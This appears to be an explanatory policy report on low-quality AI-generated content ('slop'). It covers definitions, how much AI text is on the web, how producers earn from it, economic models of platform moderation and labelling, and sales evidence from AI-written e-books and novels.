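# Can markets correct the spread of low-quality AI-generated content, or does regulation need to step in?

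## What low-quality AI content is and how it makes money

Low-quality AI content, or slop, is text, images, music and video that people make with generative AI, usually in bulk and with little care. Generative AI is software that turns a short written instruction into finished material. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, these tools have brought the cost of producing an article or a picture close to zero. The web has been filling with material few people asked for, including AI-written diet cookbooks, news sites that report invented events and cartoons about unfaithful cats, though some of it draws enormous audiences.

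People disagree about whether anyone needs to act against low-quality AI content, or slop. Some expect it to decline without intervention because users tire of it, advertisers do not want to appear beside it, and rival platforms can compete by keeping it out, much as email providers learned to filter spam. Others argue that platforms earn money from slop while other people bear the harm, and that only the law can change that. Both positions depend on what counts as slop and who gets paid for it.

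### Definitions

The word "slop" is much older than generative AI. Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, trace it to Old English terms for dung and slime, and found it on the anonymous forum 4chan from 2010, where it became an insult for lazily made work such as films. Its current sense owes much to the programmer Simon Willison. Willison (2024), in *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content*, argued that just as not all promotional content is spam, not all AI output is slop, but that the name fits material "mindlessly generated and thrust upon someone who didn't ask for it". Willison has since shortened this definition to content that is both unrequested and unreviewed. Both conditions concern the publisher's conduct rather than the content's quality. Willison hoped that calling such material slop would make it clear that publishing it is bad behaviour,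 as the word "spam" had done for unwanted marketing.

Dictionaries define slop mainly by its low quality. Merriam-Webster, which made slop its 2025 word of the year, defines it as digital content "of low quality that is produced usually in quantity" with artificial intelligence (Fortune, 2025). The Cambridge Dictionary's broader definition, which Li and Banks quote, covers very low-quality internet content in general, "especially" when AI made it, so content made without AI can also count.

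In *Why Slop Matters*, Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026) doubt that anyone will ever draw a clean boundary around slop. They instead describe a family resemblance, a set of traits that most slop shares. It has superficial competence, meaning that it looks skilled but lacks substance, craft or anything its maker wanted to communicate. It takes far less effort to make than it would without AI, and it can be mass-produced. Kommers and colleagues also make the best case for slop. They argue that a great deal of content has a willing audience too small to cover the cost of making it, and that cheap production makes this content viable. They ask why slop continues to proliferate if it has so little value. One possible answer is that it meets unmet demand. Another is that makers are paid for views, and a view is weak evidence that the viewer got anything out of it.

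For anyone thinking about rules, the most useful attempt comes from two law professors at Boston University. Silbey and Hartzog, in *AI Slop*, a draft from September 2026, propose a test with three parts:

- Negligible exertion: little thought, revision or judgment went into the output.
- Asymmetrical imposition: the recipient has to do the work that the sender skipped, such as rereading, filling gaps and correcting errors.
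- Domain degradation: over time, output of this kind damages the field it lands in, for instance research or music.

Each part of the test is a matter of degree, so a work can be slop to a greater or lesser extent. Silbey and Hartzog deliberately leave out quality. According to an account of the draft on the website of HaystackID, an electronic-discovery firm, a quality standard would classify every clumsy first draft as slop but not a polished report that nobody takes responsibility for. Their test also excludes useful automation. An AI-generated earthquake alert takes almost no effort and leaves recipients to deal with any errors, but it is not slop because it does not degrade the field it serves. This third part of the test is the hardest to apply, because whether one upload helps degrade music or web search depends on what thousands of other uploaders do, which a moderator or judge cannot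 see from a single file.

Ordinary users mix all of these ideas. Li and Banks analysed 516 Reddit posts and comments containing the phrase "AI slop", written between January 2023 and October 2025 in six forums. The largest theme, which they counted 305 times, was defects in the content, such as merged bodies, cruelty to animals and plots that make no sense. In 35 of those instances, people objected to the content's origin. One poster liked an image's message but demanded that a human artist redraw it. In another 110 instances, people blamed platforms for pushing the content at them, 103 concerned resistance to it, and 68 expressed enjoyment. Li and Banks conclude that slop is AI-made content with built-in defects, made possible by how platforms work, and that audiences dispute its worth. Their sample shows what people mean by the word, but not how many viewers dislike the content, because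 everyone in it was already discussing slop.

Here, slop means low-quality content made with AI, usually in bulk and with little human care. This definition keeps the dictionary's emphasis on quality, which users and buyers react to, and adds the carelessness that Willison and the law professors single out. The boundary of what counts as slop is still unclear. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) had expert writers mark up 150 news articles and 100 question-and-answer passages, and found that yes-or-no verdicts varied from one person to the next. Existing automated tools did not reliably reproduce the human judgments either. Both a platform trying to filter slop and a court trying to rule on it would face this difficulty.

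### Spam, misinformation, deepfakes and careful work

Spam is unsolicited bulk messaging, mostly advertising, and the sender picks the recipients. Slop more often sits in a feed, a search result or a shop until a recommendation system or a reader finds it. The two overlap when someone uses AI to write junk messages, which Willison suggested calling "slom".

Misinformation is false or misleading, whereas slop may be true or may make no claim at all. A deepfake is a realistic AI imitation of a real person or event, which can take care to make and may have a single victim. *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (Weedon, François and Ponak, 2026) describes a "Slop Funnel", developed at a Columbia University workshop in March 2026, that sorts AI content by intent and intensity of harm. Creative and productive uses are at the wide end, followed by low-effort, mass-produced material that clutters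 feeds without being plainly harmful, then deliberate harm such as election misinformation, and finally scams and sexual abuse imagery at the narrow end. Platforms know roughly what to do about the two ends. Several participants objected that the funnel favours whatever platforms can easily measure, when many of slop's harms are small and spread across society, such as the extra time people spend checking what they read.

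The categories also overlap, because slop made to attract views can misinform people. In December 2025, a 17-year-old in Burkina Faso posted an AI video of a fictional military coup in Paris, which reached 12 million views on Facebook. Weedon and colleagues report that he had shown little interest in politics. He was looking for something that would catch on, and had already tried videos of whales raining from the sky and lions attacking pedestrians before he moved on to fake breaking news.

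The journalist Deni Ellis Béchard points out that museums have displayed AI pieces made under close human guidance. The use of AI alone therefore doesn't show whether a work is good or bad.

### Three hard cases

In one 60-second AI-made cartoon, a poor ginger cat saves up for a ring but loses his partner to a rich white cat with a luxury car. Li and Banks put its views at 186.5 million. A stray third leg appears in the car scene, and the ginger cat has human fingers. The cartoon is slop by the dictionary's definition and has all three traits that Kommers and colleagues list. It is less clearly slop under Silbey and Hartzog's test, because viewers who enjoy a cartoon bear little burden, but this report counts it as slop. Its popularity matters because, if people like it, a market that keeps supplying it is not obviously failing. A case for regulation would then have to rest on harm to others,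 or on the claim that view counts misrepresent what viewers want.

An AI travel guide can be slop even if it is accurate. Willison's original example of slop was inaccurate, a Microsoft guide that recommended the Ottawa Food Bank to tourists. But a guide could get every museum and opening hour right and still be dull. If an editor checked it and a publisher takes responsibility for it, it is only boring. If nobody checked it, the reader has to, because an accurate unchecked page looks exactly like an inaccurate one. And if the same operator publishes ten thousand of these unchecked guides, they push better pages down in search results even though each one is correct, and the operator is producing slop. Whether a guide is slop therefore depends partly on the batch it belongs to, so anyone who judges one page at a time will miss it.

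A clickbait video made by a person without AI is not slop in the sense used here, although Cambridge's definition would include it. The exclusion is a little arbitrary, since the video wastes just as much of the viewer's time, and Shaib and colleagues found passages with the marks of slop in a human-written news article. But AI lowers the cost of making such content, which increases the quantity. Human-made clickbait is still useful for comparing remedies, because labeling AI content would not affect it, while a platform that stopped paying for views of low-quality content would reduce the income from both.

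### How much AI text is on the web

The best recent measurement of AI-written text on the open web is the Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026). The researchers drew 10,000 English-language pages at random from each of 49 snapshots of the web and ran the text through Open Pangram, an AI detector. In the latest sample, from July 2026, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%. The rate was highest on commercial sites. In early 2026 it was about 9% on .com addresses, under 5% on .org and around 1% on .edu and .gov.

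These figures count pages that AI wrote or substantially edited, which can include both careful essays polished with a chatbot and nonsense. Nobody graded the pages for quality, so the 10% is not the share of slop. It is not the share of what people read either, because many pages get hardly any visitors. The 35% is less reliable than the 10% because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, and those pages are not a random subset, according to the methodology from Pew Research Center. A separate study using a different archive also found 35% for newly published websites, which lends the figure some support. The detector wrongly flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, too few to explain the rise.

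Pew's count leaves out images and video, and under-represents pages behind a paywall or a login. It therefore misses much of social media, where the share of AI-generated text can be very different. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn’s ‘seems like AI slop’ button* that the detection company Pangram flagged more than 40% of LinkedIn's long-form posts as entirely AI-generated.

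### How slop earns money

The most familiar way to make money from this content is to take a share of advertising revenue. A platform such as YouTube sells advertisements beside videos and passes part of the income to the uploader. Weedon and colleagues cite reported YouTube advertising rates of about $1 per 1,000 views in Pakistan and $5 to $7 in the United States, so a producer in a low-wage country does best by making videos for Americans. Tutorials advise producers in countries that the payment schemes exclude to open accounts through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. Producers also rely on volume, and one children's channel, Jo Jo Funland, has put out as many as 50 new videos in a day.

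Platforms pay creator bonuses from their own budgets to reward popular posts. Willison relates that the journalist Jason Koebler traced much of Facebook's AI imagery in 2024 to people in countries such as India and the Philippines who were gaming its Creator Bonus Program, often after watching get-rich-quick videos on YouTube. As of August 2026, TikTok's Creator Rewards Program required 100,000 views in the previous 30 days, which excluded small accounts and gave everyone else a reason to try for widely viewed posts.

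A subscription music service, by contrast, typically sets aside a fixed share of its monthly fees for rights holders and divides it by number of plays. Suppose the pool is $1 million and subscribers play 100 million tracks, so each play earns one cent. If slop then adds 10 million plays but no new subscribers, each play earns about 0.91 cents, and the other rights holders together lose about $91,000 to the slop's owners.

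Some producers sell AI content such as books and music, but even then the person who chooses a title does not always pay for it. American libraries that use the e-book service Hoopla pay a fee whenever a member borrows a title, and Willison notes that the catalogue has been filling with AI books, such as a fatty-liver cookbook promising 2,000 days of recipes. Other producers sell instruction. The maker of the coup video earned €7 from it, then advertised lessons in AI video at about €10 an hour. He told a news agency that at least five clients had contacted him within a week.

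Finally, some websites exist to carry advertisements. The journalist Jean-Marc Manach found more than 8,300 AI-generated fake news sites in French alone. Weedon and colleagues describe how the operators, who specialise in search rankings, try to get their stories into Google Discover, the feed of suggested articles on Android phones and in Google's app. One invented story was about French banknotes ceasing to exist. Readers who tap on such a story land on a page of advertisements, many supplied through Google's AdSense network, and an operator can make thousands of euros a day. The networks behind "Shrimp Jesus", a run of Facebook images in 2024 that merged Christ with crustaceans, also later sent their followers to sites heavy with advertising or to scams.

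In all these cases the producer's decision comes down to simple arithmetic. The number of views that a video needs to recover its cost is

views = 1,000 × cost ÷ payment per 1,000 views.

As an illustration, if a platform pays $2 per 1,000 views, a video that costs $200 to make needs 100,000 views to break even, while one that costs $0.50 needs 250. For $200, a producer could make 400 of the cheaper videos and break even if one reached 100,000 views and the other 399 got none.

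The same calculation shows how much a filter would have to catch. If a platform removes 90% of the cheap videos before they earn anything, the producer has to make ten for each one that survives. The cost per survivor rises to $5 and the break-even point to 2,500 views, which is still modest. To raise the cost per survivor to $200, the filter would have to catch 99.75%. Withholding payment can work with less precision, because requiring accounts to reach a certain size before they earn anything affects every small producer at once, including human beginners.

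Real payments are far less regular than the example's $2 per 1,000 views. A payment of €7 for 12 million views is about 0.06 euro cents per 1,000. Labour, software subscriptions and the risk of losing an account also add to costs. The example still shows that when production is nearly free, a producer can tolerate a very high failure rate, so a modest drop in the audience for slop need not stop anyone from making it.

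### Market correction and regulation

Market correction here means that users, buyers, advertisers and platforms reduce slop in their own interest, without a legal duty to do so. A platform's own rules count as market action unless a law requires them. By mid-2025 YouTube had stopped sharing advertising revenue with channels clearly engaged in automated slop production. The music shop Bandcamp bars tracks that AI made wholly or in substantial part. In July 2026 LinkedIn announced a "seems like AI slop" button, and users clicked it more than a million times in its first two weeks. LinkedIn then said that members' views of what it classed as slop had fallen 40% from a few weeks earlier. This is the right kind of evidence for market correction because it concerns a result and not just a policy, but LinkedIn chose the classification, did the counting and covered only a few weeks.

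Regulation means state-backed labelling duties, taxes, liability and duties on platforms. Since August 2026, EU law has required most providers of generative AI to add a machine-readable mark to their output, with a grace period until December for systems already on sale. Adding the mark counts as complying with regulation if a provider does it because of that law, but not if it did so in 2025 to please its customers.

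Court decisions also count as regulation. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing platforms that addict young users, and a company that changes its feed to avoid a similar verdict is responding to liability. Quebec's legislature voted unanimously in the same month to call on parties to follow a code of conduct on AI in campaigns, but this report doesn't count such requests as regulation, because a party that ignores the code faces only criticism. It is harder to classify what a company does out of fear of a future law. This report counts it as market action because the company has no legal duty to act, although the legislature deserves some of the credit.

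## Why a market might filter junk content, and why it might fail

The case for leaving slop to the market rests on five premises, though its supporters rarely set them all out:

1. People dislike slop, or at least prefer other content when they can get it.
2. They can identify it, or someone acting for them can, such as a platform, an editor or the maker of a filter.
3. Platforms lose money by showing it, because users or advertisers leave.
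4. Producers give up when slop stops paying.
5. Few of the costs fall on people outside the transaction.

The first four explain why slop would decline, and the fifth concerns whether it would decline far enough. If much of the harm falls on people who don't use the platforms, the platforms and their users could settle on an amount of slop that suits them but still harms others.

### Who makes the market argument

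The legal researcher Jiawei Zhang makes the fullest version of the argument in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024), which argues that competition can reduce harmful content, bias and misinformation in chatbot answers without direct controls on output. Chatbots compete with one another and with newspapers, websites and search engines, where users can check an answer. For this to work, users must be able to switch easily, and some of them must notice when quality falls. Not everyone has to notice, because a company that is losing its more critical users already has a reason to improve. Zhang also warns that strict rules keep new firms out, and that regulators have overestimated the dangers of new media before. The US Federal Communications Commission once required broadcasters to cover controversial issues in a balanced way, and dropped the rule in 1987 after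 the number of outlets had grown.

Social feeds meet these conditions less well than chatbots do. Social networks are hard to leave because they become more useful when a person's friends use them, which Zhang points out is not true of chatbots. Zhang also concedes that even careful users may not notice when a search engine's ranking gets worse, and a feed is closer to a ranking than to a chatbot's answer. Zhang supports some regulation, in the form of transparency rules, and accepts that markets can fail where the harm is indirect and slow to appear, as with copyright and privacy.

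A more recent statement is *Meta’s AI Image Tool Pullback Shows the Market* (2026), by David Inserra, a fellow at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Inserra cites Muse Image, a tool that let people alter pictures from public Instagram accounts, which Meta withdrew soon after launch because users objected. He concludes that unwanted tools fail without government force, and that existing law can deal with people who abuse AI. The episode shows a platform giving way to angry users, but those users knew what they objected to, and their own photographs were at stake. Someone who scrolls past a dull video has little reason to complain.

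The economist Joshua Gans takes a middle position in *Sloppy AI Entry*. Gans welcomes cheaper production because it lets more people create, and has little sympathy for established creators who resent the competition. But the cost of publishing used to keep out more bad content than good, so removing it helps bad content most, and someone has to sort the good from the bad. Filters did this for email, a precedent that the Reuters Institute's *AI-generated slop is quietly conquering the internet* also raises. Gans doubts that filters will work as well here, because better AI will get past them. The alternative is trusted publishers, backed by a public record that anyone can use to check that an image came from the publisher and has not been altered. Private firms could supply all of this.

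There is some historical support for optimism about markets. Béchard compares slop to the output of Grub Street, the London district where poor writers in the early 1700s turned out whatever would sell. Critics despised it, yet Samuel Johnson made his early living there, and Daniel Defoe and Jonathan Swift wrote for the same market. A market full of junk can evidently support good work too, although AI can produce junk far faster than Grub Street's writers could.

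### Lemons, externalities and congestion

The argument that the market will fail to filter junk draws on three ideas from economics. The first is the lemons problem, which George Akerlof described in 1970 using the example of used cars. Suppose a careful cookbook is worth $20 to a reader and a slop cookbook is worth $4. If shoppers can't tell them apart and expect half to be slop, they will pay at most $12. An author who needs $15 to cover the cost of testing recipes stops writing, the share of slop rises, and shoppers lower their offers towards $4. Readers would have paid $15 for the careful book, but its author had no convincing way to show them which one it was. Reviews, brands and refunds are the usual private remedies. The problem is harder to solve in a free feed in one respect, because the maker of a careful video can't charge more per view than the maker of a careless one.

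*An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity* (2026) extends this idea to audiences that change their habits. When choosing carefully takes too much effort, people stop doing it, and creators then have less reason to make anything good. Whether quality collapses depends on how easily people can tell good content from bad, not on how much good content there was at the start. If that is right, a platform with good content today is still at risk and should make good work easier to recognise before quality falls.

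An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in a transaction. The usual example here is the time people spend sorting through junk content. If a million people each take ten seconds to work out that a video is fake, together they lose nearly 2,800 hours, and the producer bears none of that loss. *I Hate Wasting Time on Identifying AI Slop*, a newsletter essay, makes this complaint about brands that advertise with AI images and adds that students now bear the same burden. The loss is only partly external, because the people sorting are often the platform's own users, and the platform loses money if they leave in annoyance.

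Someone fooled by an invented story on one site may stop believing accurate reports on another, and neither the story's producer nor the first site bears that harm. Gans considers this the critical problem, since people who trust nothing cannot be informed. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more distant harm. In the paper's model, better AI leads creators to rely on it more, their work grows more alike, and AI companies then train on that work, which makes later models worse. This can happen even if the companies keep buying fresh human work. The result is theoretical, and the paper does not measure such a decline.

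Congestion means that additional content makes everything else harder to find. A reader who opens travel guides at random, from a pool of ten good ones and ten poor ones, needs about two tries on average to find a good one. If an operator adds 180 more poor guides, the reader needs about 18. This happens even if the reader recognises a poor guide at a glance, so congestion, unlike the lemons problem, does not require anyone to be fooled. Good guides can cause congestion too, if they are less useful to this reader than the ones they displace. *Taxing the Slop*, a policy essay, therefore treats the volume of AI output as the externality, so officials would not have to separate good output from bad.

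### The Zhang and Zhang model

*The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025; neither author is Jiawei Zhang) combines these ideas in one formal model. The model has producers, a single dominant platform, and consumers who can make the effort to check whether an item is any good.

In the model, producers make both high-quality and low-quality content from AI and skilled human labour. AI can easily replace people in making low-quality content, but for high-quality content neither can do much without the other. When AI gets cheaper, the cost of low-quality content therefore falls further. The size of each fall depends on AI's share of the cost. In Zhang and Zhang's simulation, AI makes up about 88% of the cost of low-quality content and 27% of the cost of high-quality content, so a 10% fall in the price of AI cuts the two costs by roughly 9% and 3%. This gap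 depends on AI being cheap compared with labour. If AI and labour cost the same and counted equally in production, cheaper AI would at first reduce the cost of both kinds of content equally.

Next, the platform decides how strongly to promote each kind of content and how much to moderate. In simplified notation, its profit is

profit = θρ[gG + b(1 − m)B] − C(m).

Here G and B are the amounts of good and bad content, and g and b are how strongly the platform promotes each. The platform removes a share m of the bad content, at a cost of C(m). Each promoted unit brings in ρ of advertising revenue, and the platform keeps a share θ of it. Producers then choose what to make, and consumers choose what to check.

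Zhang and Zhang conclude that the outcome is inefficient for three reasons:

- Producers of low-quality content do not pay for the harm it does to consumers and to general trust.
- The platform moderates too little and promotes too much low-quality content, because it pursues engagement instead of social benefit.
- Consumers check too little, because much of the benefit of checking goes to other people.

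They also derive a "paradox of AI progress", in which cheaper AI leads to more low-quality content and lower social welfare. They tested this in a simulation with 100 producers and 300 consumers, using five prices for AI and four levels of the ease with which AI replaces labour. Low-quality content took up 95% of the attention market at the lowest AI price and 57% at the highest, but the price of AI was only weakly related to welfare. The correlation was 0.167, so price accounted for less than 3% of the variation in welfare. With 20 combinations of settings, a correlation that weak could easily arise by chance, although Zhang and Zhang describe the overall result as a strong validation. Their policy tests also suggest that the harm from low-quality content can change while the amount stays about the same. The combination of policies that raised welfare most, by 2.3%, barely changed the share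 of low-quality content.

The model is also hard to apply to slop. Zhang and Zhang define low-quality content as something that may mislead and that harms consumers and social trust. Fake news fits this definition, but the cartoon about the unfaithful cat may not, since the two sides disagree about whether it harms viewers.

### What changes when users can leave

In the profit formula, moderation can only lose money. Raising the moderation level m removes content that earns revenue and adds to costs, with no offsetting gain. Moderation also does not affect what producers supply. A platform that maximised this formula would therefore never moderate, but that result alone does not show that the market fails, because the formula omits the main reason a platform might moderate, which is that users annoyed by slop may leave.

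Elsewhere in the paper, Zhang and Zhang suggest measuring lost trust by comparing how many users leave after heavy and light exposure to low-quality content. Their simulated platform also weighs revenue against users' trust, under what they call a retention constraint. But the trust term is printed with a minus sign, so the platform would moderate less whenever moderation increased trust. The sign is presumably a mistake, but because of it, we can't easily tell how much the risk of losing users restrained the simulated platform.

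A simple example shows how much the omission matters. Suppose a platform earns $200,000 a day, a fifth of it, or $40,000, from slop. If it removes the slop, users watch other videos, which earn 90% as much, or $36,000. Removal costs $4,000 a day, which is 2% of revenue. If more than 2% of the audience would otherwise have left, removal pays, before the cost of filtering. In general, removal pays when

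share of audience kept > slop's share of revenue × (1 − r) + filtering cost ÷ total revenue,

where r is what the replacement videos earn as a fraction of what slop earned. If filtering costs $6,000 a day, the threshold rises from 2% to 5%. If the replacements earn only half as much as slop did, it is 10% even with free filtering. With no replacements at all, as in Zhang and Zhang's formula, it is 20%. So the strength of the market's correction depends heavily on whether slop is much better at holding attention than the next video in the queue.

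Filtering may be expensive because, as Weedon and colleagues observe, slop is hard to classify and its removal is hard to justify. The benefit may also be slow to appear. A week-long test would reveal the $4,000 daily loss but could miss users who take months to leave. And annoyed users do not always leave. *The AI Slop Problem* (2026), a post on the blog NeuroLogica, describes the effort of finding genuine work on the craft marketplace Etsy. People who tire of it may leave the site, give up on telling genuine work from AI, or stop caring about the difference. Only the first response clearly loses the platform customers. The post's writer has little hope that large technology companies will put users ahead of profit.

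Even a platform that accounts for every user it loses to slop will ignore the harm to everyone else. Suppose slop drives away 1% of the audience, worth $2,000 a day, and removing it would cost $4,000 a day. The platform keeps the slop because removing it would mean a net loss of $2,000 a day. If the slop also costs musicians, publishers and other outsiders $10,000 a day, removal would be worthwhile overall unless viewers valued the slop very highly, but the platform's loss from removing it would be the same.

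### Models that reach other conclusions

In some models, the platform has a stronger reason to act. Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, assumes that AI content is no worse than human work but is concentrated in the genres that AI tools produce most readily. Nearly all creators use the free AI tool, so some genres are oversupplied and viewers with other tastes find too little. In a simple version with two equally popular genres, if AI puts 80% of all content into one of them, the platform's revenue falls by about 5%. The platform can raise its profit by paying some creators extra, which encourages valuable human work without requiring software to detect AI. If such a scheme worked in practice, the case for a market solution would depend less on people being able to identify slop. The theory is not settled, though, as Chaimanowong also cites a 2025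 model by Luo, Manzoor and Yang in which the platform earns most when it pays creators no compensation.

*Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, a later paper by Zhang and Zhang (2026), allows consumers to leave, and their earlier paradox then holds only under some conditions. Each consumer now suffers a nuisance that grows with the volume of AI content. If people mind it only a little, welfare rises steadily as AI spreads. If they mind it more, welfare rises and then falls, and at high sensitivity it drops sharply. A ban would therefore make people worse off in the mild case and might help them in the severe one. One step in the proof looks doubtful because it has the most quality-conscious consumers leaving. Everyone suffers the same nuisance and these consumers gain most from good content, so they should be the last to leave.

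The effect of AI content also depends on how good the AI is. According to the University of Florida's *“AI slop” hurts consumers and creators. But high-quality AI could help both* (2026), the marketing professor Tianxin Zou and two colleagues modelled a platform as its AI tools improved. Middling AI content clogged recommendations and hurt both viewers and professionals, while expert-level AI could benefit both. *Pandora Box or Golden Fleece* (Gao, Wang and Huang, 2025) finds a more mixed result, in which AI tools can raise quality while creators become less creative and charge less. *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition* (Yao, Li and colleagues) shows that human and AI content can coexist in a stable balance, so a flood of AI content need not drive out human creators.

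Zou recommends labels because they let viewers who can identify professional work go straight to it. Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, find that labels can also do harm. In their model, viewers mark down anything labelled as AI. If an AI video is 20% better than a human one, but viewers value labelled videos at only 70% of their quality, the AI video attracts less engagement (1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84, against 1). The creator then makes the worse video unless AI saves a lot of money. Required labels always reduce creators' combined profit, and they reduce the total quality of content when AI is better than human work. This treats the viewers' discount as a mistake, but if people do value human authorship, the label gives them information they want.

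The results from Wu and colleagues are more favourable to labels for slop, which is by definition poor. They find that requiring labels raises total quality when AI work is worse than human work. But the platform gains from requiring them only when AI content is of middling value and saves a moderate amount of money. When AI content is very poor, the platform earns more without labels. A legal duty to label could therefore help where labels would improve what is on the platform but the platform has no financial reason to require them. A ban would be less precise, because it would also remove the niche material that Kommers and colleagues defend.

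### What each premise predicts

The models disagree mostly because they start from different assumptions about how many users leave, how much congestion bothers them and how good AI content is. Only observation can settle those questions. A fall in slop would not be enough to vindicate the market argument, because a new law could also cause it, and so could AI improving until people no longer called its output slop. The premises make more specific predictions:

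| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| People dislike slop | People who know what they are getting choose other content, or pay less for slop | Slop keeps its audience after people learn what it is |
| Someone can identify it | Readers or software separate slop from careful work, with few false positives, and keep up with new AI models | Accuracy drops with each new model, or filters often block human work |
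| Platforms lose money by showing it | Users who see more slop leave sooner than similar users who see less, and platforms that remove it hold or raise their revenue | Platforms can identify slop but continue to promote it, and their revenue does not suffer |
| Producers give up when it stops paying | Total uploads fall after platforms cut payments | Producers move to other platforms, or earn money by selling courses and sending viewers to scams |
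| Few costs fall on outsiders | Trust in other publishers and the earnings of human creators hold steady as slop grows | Both decline, even where platforms and their users are content |

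## Whether buyers reject AI content in markets where they pay

A purchase is better evidence of what people value than a view on a free feed. Economists have compared AI content's share of supply with its share of demand in e-books and stock images, and the streaming service Deezer publishes similar figures for music. These figures cover all AI content, including careful work, so they are only a rough test of whether people dislike slop.

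### E-books on Amazon

In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) counted new English-language e-books on Amazon by searching the store's 30 categories month by month. Releases stayed at about 100,000 a month from 2020 to mid-2022 and passed 300,000 a month in late 2025. Travel grew most, with about nine times as many new titles in its busiest month of 2025 as in its busiest month of 2022. According to the data blog FlowingData, Amazon told The New York Times that its internal figures do not show that level of growth, but would not share them.

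Reimers and Waldfogel ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 randomly chosen books through the AI-text detector Pangram and counted a book as AI if Pangram flagged any of its preview. The AI share was close to zero through 2022, then reached 30% in 2023, 45% in 2024 and more than 60% during 2025. A rough estimate made without a detector is similar. If human authors kept publishing 100,000 books a month and all the others were AI books, the AI share would be two-thirds in a month with 300,000 releases.

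Amazon does not publish sales, so Reimers and Waldfogel use the number of customer ratings, which closely tracks sales in a separate dataset. AI books averaged 5.9 ratings and other books 81.9. Much of that gap exists because AI books are newer and cluster in certain categories. After adjusting for both, they estimate that an AI book collects 61% fewer ratings over six years. AI books also score about 0.2 stars lower than comparable human ones. AI books cost $7.93 on average and human ones $16.53, so high prices do not explain the weak demand.

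Few of these shoppers were knowingly rejecting AI. Amazon requires authors to disclose AI-generated text to the company but does not tell customers. Even without this information, shoppers apparently avoided many of the weaker books, perhaps with the help of reviews and free samples, which gives some support to the market argument.

AI itself accounts for only part of the gap. Reimers and Waldfogel also collected every title in eight small subcategories, so they could compare books by the same author. In 2023, AI books in these subcategories drew 89% fewer ratings than human ones, but only 35% fewer than the same author's other work. Most of the gap arose because less successful authors were more likely to use AI. By 2025, the overall gap had narrowed to 78%, and the gap between books by the same author had also shrunk. If that continues, AI books will sell better, though fewer of them may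 be low quality.

### How much readers gained

Reimers and Waldfogel have revised the paper several times, and their estimate of the benefit to readers has fallen sharply since the first version. They measure this benefit as consumer surplus, the value readers get from books beyond the price they pay. In the January 2026 version, they estimated that AI could eventually raise consumer surplus by a quarter to a half. They compared books from before and after AI writing tools arrived, without using an AI detector to separate AI-written books from human-written ones.

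The National Bureau of Economic Research summary *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026) gives much lower figures from a similar comparison. If the number of releases had stayed the same while their average appeal fell, surplus would have dropped by 13%. But releases rose from 3.6 million in 2020–22 to 6.7 million in 2023–25, so surplus instead rose by about 5%. At the peak release rate, the gain would be about 10%.

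The May revision used the detector to compare all the books released each year with the human-written ones alone. It found that AI books raised surplus by 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. The latest revision, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026), gives no percentage in its abstract and describes the gain as "only modestly" positive. "Usage" in the new title fits the evidence better than the earlier "quality", since a count of ratings measures how many people bought a book, not how good it was.

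The May calculation also has a limitation that matters for slop. In simplified form, it is

surplus = k × ln(1 + S^(1 − σ)).

S is the sum of appeal scores for all books on sale, k is a constant, and σ is higher when readers see books as closer substitutes. Reimers and Waldfogel set σ at 0.443. At that value, if AI books add 10% to S, surplus rises by about 5.5% rather than 10%, because some of the AI books' readers would otherwise have bought another book. At a σ of 0.75, surplus rises by about 2.4%.

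In this formula, every extra book adds at least a little to S, so AI books can only make readers better off. The formula leaves out the time people spend searching through poor books and the money they waste on them. The 7.2% is therefore an estimate of what readers gained from wider choice, before subtracting the harm from congestion described earlier.

The paper's findings on established authors also changed. The January version reported an increase in better-quality output from authors who were publishing before AI, and the May version reported that AI had not displaced them. The latest abstract adds that their output of books without AI stayed stable while their total releases rose, so the extra books must contain AI.

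### Self-published novels

In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) used daily sales data from a large publisher to study what authors earn, which the number of books they publish does not show. Their sample has 14,419 genre novels, nearly all self-published, that went on sale between January 2023 and March 2026. They ran the full text of each novel through Pangram, an AI detector, and classed it as substantially AI if more than 25% of the text was flagged.

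| Amount of AI text | Share of titles | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

These shares cover each book's advance orders and first 90 days on sale. On average, a substantially AI-generated novel sold about 53% as many copies as a novel with no AI text. Readers preferred the human novels, but many still bought the AI ones.

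The AI novels' share of sales also grew, from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. By then, substantially AI novels made up 31% of new entrants to the top 25 in their genres. Chakrabarty and colleagues built these rankings from their own sample, so they are not Amazon's bestseller lists. Part of the rise reflects the growing number of AI titles. The most successful AI novel earned $643,000 in a year from about 80,000 sales, before Amazon took its commission.

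Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that the rapid increase in titles has diluted authors' income. By early 2026 the catalogue was 38 times its size in the first quarter of 2023, while quarterly revenue was only 8.9 times as high, but this comparison exaggerates the problem. The sample contains no books from before 2023, so even a steady rate of release would have multiplied the catalogue by 13 over those 13 quarters. Older books also tend to sell more slowly, which would lower average revenue per book even without AI.

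A better comparison uses each book's revenue up to its 90th day on sale. Between the 2023 and 2025 releases, revenue per book fell in six of eight genres. Among novels with no AI text, it fell in seven, so adding poorly selling AI books to the average does not fully explain the decline. The exception was the combined genre of fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, where AI text appeared last and was least common, and where revenue per human novel rose 35%. This fits the dilution theory, but fantasy may have been growing for other reasons. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe all of these comparisons as associations and do not claim causation.

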